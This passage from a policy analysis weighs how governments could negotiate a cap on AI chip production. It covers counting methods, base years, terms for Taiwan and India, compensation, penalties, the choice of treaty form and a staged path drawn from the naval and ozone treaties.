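Tuna fishing offers a better model for sharing out production. Taiwan belongs to the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific, under the name "Chinese Taipei" and with the status of a "fishing entity". China is also a member, and the commission sets a bigeye tuna catch limit for each of them. A chip agreement could create a category of "producing entity" with a quota and a say in decisions, but no claim to statehood. Chinese officials could accept this without changing their position on Taiwan, though they might still refuse because chips matter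 far more to Beijing than tuna.

If even that failed, Taiwan could follow the rules without being a party, as it did with the Montreal Protocol. It could not join the protocol, but it cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals in step with members to avoid their trade restrictions.

### Whose chips to count

Governments at a summit would have to agree on a unit for measuring chip production, such as the H100-equivalent, which counts each chip by its computing performance relative to Nvidia's H100. The ozone treaty is a good precedent because it weights chemicals by how much they deplete ozone. A technical committee could revise the chip weights as designs change. Governments would then have to decide which country's total each chip counts toward.

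Suppose the world makes 100 units of AI computing capacity a year, and governments at a summit agree to cut every country's units by half. The numbers are invented but roughly resemble today's industry. Each cell shows a country's units before and after the cut.

| | By place of manufacture | By designer's nationality | By place of installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 80 → 40 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
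| United States | 10 → 5 | 92 → 46 | 70 → 35 |
| South Korea | 6 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| China | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 10 → 5 |
| India | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Others | 0 → 0 | 4 → 2 | 14 → 7 |
| **Total** | **100 → 50** | **100 → 50** | **100 → 50** |

If governments count by place of manufacture, Taiwan gives up 40 of the 50 units. But TSMC can also choose which customers to supply, and charge them more because chips are scarce.

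If governments count chips by designer, American companies would give up 46 units and decide where to make the rest. They could keep all their orders in Arizona and South Korea and cut only those in Taiwan. Taiwan's output would then fall by 48 units to 32, while the United States would make 10, South Korea 6 and China 2.

Counting chips where they are installed could be even worse for Taiwan. China could keep making its 4 units, since it would have a quota of 5. If American and South Korean factories also kept their orders, Taiwan would make 30 units and bear the entire cut of 50. This method might appeal to Trump, who said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. He could decide which of them received the 35 American units.

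So Taiwan would want chips counted where they are made, and China would prefer them counted where they are installed, at least until its factories grow. Negotiators could combine the two, as the ozone treaty does. A limit on production would stop buyers from making Taiwan bear the whole cut, and a limit on installation would stop the United States from taking nearly all the remaining chips.

The base year would matter as much as the count. At the recent rate of growth, a cap based on 2025 would be 60 per cent lower than the same cap based on 2026. China would want a later year because it plans to multiply its production of advanced chips. A future base year would reward companies for rushing to make more chips first. Negotiators in Montreal avoided this by choosing a year that had already ended.

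### What India and other latecomers would get

India would lose almost nothing from a cap today, but its government would expect something in return for giving up the chance to build advanced fabs.

India has held out for better terms before. It refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons and forbade everyone else to build them. In 2008 nuclear suppliers agreed to sell it civilian fuel and technology anyway. It also stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until rich countries had agreed to pay.

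India has a weaker bargaining position on chips than it had on nuclear technology or CFCs. It had nuclear technology before suppliers gave it an exemption, and it was already making CFCs when it bargained over the ozone treaty. But it can't build a leading-edge fab without machines from countries that would probably be inside the agreement. It can still offer a huge market and many engineers, and its consent would make other developing countries more willing to join. NDTV Profit expects India to support American policy on growth and technology at the G20 summit while pressing the concerns of developing countries, and India would probably approach a chip summit the same way.

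India's best argument would be its population. It has about 18 per cent of the world's people, so dividing the 50 units in the example by population would give it 9, up from 1. The United States would get about 2 instead of 35 and would not agree, but India could use the comparison to ask for a guaranteed supply.

Such a guarantee could save India billions of dollars a year. Suppose the cap is 12 million H100-equivalents a year and India may buy 3 per cent of them, or 360,000, at the pre-cap price. If that price is $31,000 a chip and the shortage raises the market price by half, India would save about $5.6 billion a year. That is more than two-fifths of the total budget of Semicon 2.0, its new chip programme.

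The MIRI team would also offer joining countries access to members' computing clusters for beneficial uses, with technical help for poorer countries. India would probably want the right to own chips as well, since a foreign government could cut off rented computing in a dispute. Members would give up little by also promising to leave India's planned factories for older kinds of chips free of any limit, and to reserve part of any future increase in the cap for countries without advanced fabs.

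### Paying for lost sales

Higher prices would cover part of the industry's losses. At its current margin, Nvidia spends about 25 on a chip that sells for 100. If a cap halved its sales, it would have to charge 175 to earn the same gross profit:

$$0.5 \times (175 - 25) = 75 = 100 - 25$$

A price rise of 75 per cent seems possible when a few large companies are competing for chips, though it would be a heavy burden on everyone else. Fabs and memory plants would be worse off than Nvidia because they have to pay for their buildings and machines even when production falls, so they would have the best claim to compensation.

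Governments could raise the money by auctioning the right to buy chips. Buyers, rather than taxpayers, would then pay for the limit. The auction would also take some of the windfall that a shortage would otherwise give to quota holders. But a government that came to depend on the revenue might be reluctant to tighten the cap.

### Penalties, duration and leaving

A country outside the agreement could sell the chips that members had agreed not to make. The MIRI team would deny such countries chips and chipmaking machines, and ban imports of AI services developed there. It compares these measures to the sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme. If a country seemed close to building superintelligence, members could go as far as seizing or disabling its hardware.

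Most of these penalties would be excessive for a company that had only exceeded its quota. A fine, or a smaller quota the following year, would be easier to impose and more believable. Members would also have to decide who judges violations. If every penalty needed unanimous consent, the United States and China could each block penalties against themselves.

The naval treaty had a fixed term of nearly 15 years and required two years' notice to leave. The Montreal Protocol has no end date, and a country can leave with a year's notice after four years as a member. Governments that doubt the danger would more readily accept a fixed term, but companies would plan for its end, and some would build factories ready to open the day it expired.

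The notice period should be at least as long as other members would need to restore their own production. A year might be enough if factories have only left some packaging lines idle, but a member that had closed a fab would need three to five years to replace it. The MIRI team would also require a departing country to help neutralise its own large groups of AI chips during its 12 months' notice. A country leaving in order to race ahead would probably refuse, so other members could not rely on the rule when they most needed it.

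### Two states, a club or a universal treaty

The United States and China could make a deal on their own. It would cover few of the factories that make AI chips, but the two countries have received more than four-fifths of the AI computing power added since 2022. If both limited what their companies bought and installed, TSMC would lose most of its customers for AI chips, even though it was not party to the deal. Other buyers could gradually take up the freed capacity. Scher and colleagues think that if only these two countries halted AI development, another country would catch up in a couple of years.

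A club of supply-chain states would control production more directly. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could limit nearly all chip production outside China, and they already trust one another more than any of them trusts China. But Chinese officials would see the club as another attempt to contain China, and the country would keep expanding its own factories.

A universal treaty would be fairest and would leave no country where chips could be made outside the limits, but it would be slow to negotiate. The START treaty on nuclear missiles took nine years of on-and-off negotiation between only two countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left.

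| | Two-state deal | Supply-chain club | Universal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over factories | Weak, mainly through buyers | Strong outside China | Complete if enforced |
| Role for Taiwan | None needed in the talks | Full member | Hardest to arrange |
| Main way round it | Buyers in other countries | Chinese production | Secret production or withdrawal |
| Likely speed | Fastest if both leaders want it | Several years | Slowest |

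A club that included China from the start would combine the main advantages of the first two. The Montreal Protocol grew this way, from two dozen signatories in 1987 to every country. If the agreement took effect only after states with most of the world's HBM and packaging capacity had ratified it, no member would have to cut production alone.

Ratification would be a serious obstacle in Washington, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The naval treaty passed by 74 votes to 1 and the ozone treaty by 83 to 0, but the United States had a strong interest of its own in both limits. An ordinary law passed by both chambers would need fewer votes, though a later Congress could repeal it just as easily.

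### From declarations to a binding cap

Governments could begin with steps that cost little and help to show whether a cap would work. Scher and colleagues also propose to build up their agreement in stages, as earlier arms control did. For chip production, the sequence might look like this:

| Stage | What governments would do | What should work before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare | Report advanced fabs, HBM plants, packaging lines and AI chip output in 2026 | The reports agree with suppliers' sales records |
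| 2. Test inspections | Admit inspectors to one memory plant and one packaging plant in each country that has them | Inspectors get reliable counts and no trade secrets leak |
| 3. Hold capacity | Stop licensing machines for new HBM and AI packaging lines | All members, including China, admit inspectors to every relevant plant |
| 4. Trial cap | Set quotas and publish results, with no penalties | A full year passes without a large unexplained gap |
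| 5. Binding cap | Apply penalties, pay compensation and review the limit regularly | |

Stage 3 would be the first to require anyone to give up much, and governments would be tempted to put it off. If the first four stages lasted from 2027 to the end of 2029 and nothing limited production, yearly output would rise from about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 76 million in the slow version of the earlier forecast and 469 million in the fast version. A cap at the 2026 level would then mean cutting production by 60 to 94 per cent, which governments would be unlikely to accept.

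Starting the hold at the beginning of 2028 would help in the fast version. New chips would still get about 1.6 times as powerful each year, so output would reach about 190 million in 2029. Starting the hold then would make no difference in the slow version, because companies wouldn't need the extra lines. Even with the hold, the final cap would probably have to be well above the 2026 level. Negotiators could shorten the sequence by running the declarations and test inspections at the same time.

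### How an early summit could do harm

Announcing a summit before governments were ready could cause the growth it was meant to prevent. Suppose companies expect a cap at half of next year's total output, shared in proportion to how much each makes that year. Every extra chip a company makes next year would then give it the right to make half a chip in each later year, or two and a half over five years. It might pay a company to make chips at a loss just to raise its quota. States would have the same reason to rush new factories into production.

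Using 2026 as the base year would remove most of this incentive, but only if countries believed the choice would survive the negotiations. China would have good reason to oppose that base year. Companies might also stockpile chips and memory simply because they expected a shortage.

A failed summit could also make a later one harder. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers. France and Italy did not fully participate, and the British and American navies had not settled their differences beforehand. The talks collapsed after six weeks and worsened relations between Britain and the United States. Less than two years later, Congress approved 15 new cruisers. American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to oppose an agreement, and chip companies would have far more money at stake than the shipbuilders did.

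These conditions would be hard to avoid now. The United States and China haven't publicly defined the AI incidents they want to warn each other about, which should be easier than defining an AI chip quota. The American cabinet is divided over chips, and one analyst told CNA that Chinese officials don't know whom in Washington they can talk to. China could ask for weaker export controls just for attending, which would leave the United States with less to offer once bargaining began. Leaders who wanted to show a result could also sign a vague text like the Carolina Principles and claim to have dealt with the problem.

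Failed summits don't always do lasting damage. In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev left Reykjavik without an agreement, but they had narrowed their differences, and they signed the INF missile treaty 14 months later. Their officials had been negotiating over those missiles, with interruptions, since 1981. Nobody has held such negotiations over chips, but officials and engineers from the six governments could start them without their leaders, by trying to agree on what counts as an AI chip and how many each country made in 2026.
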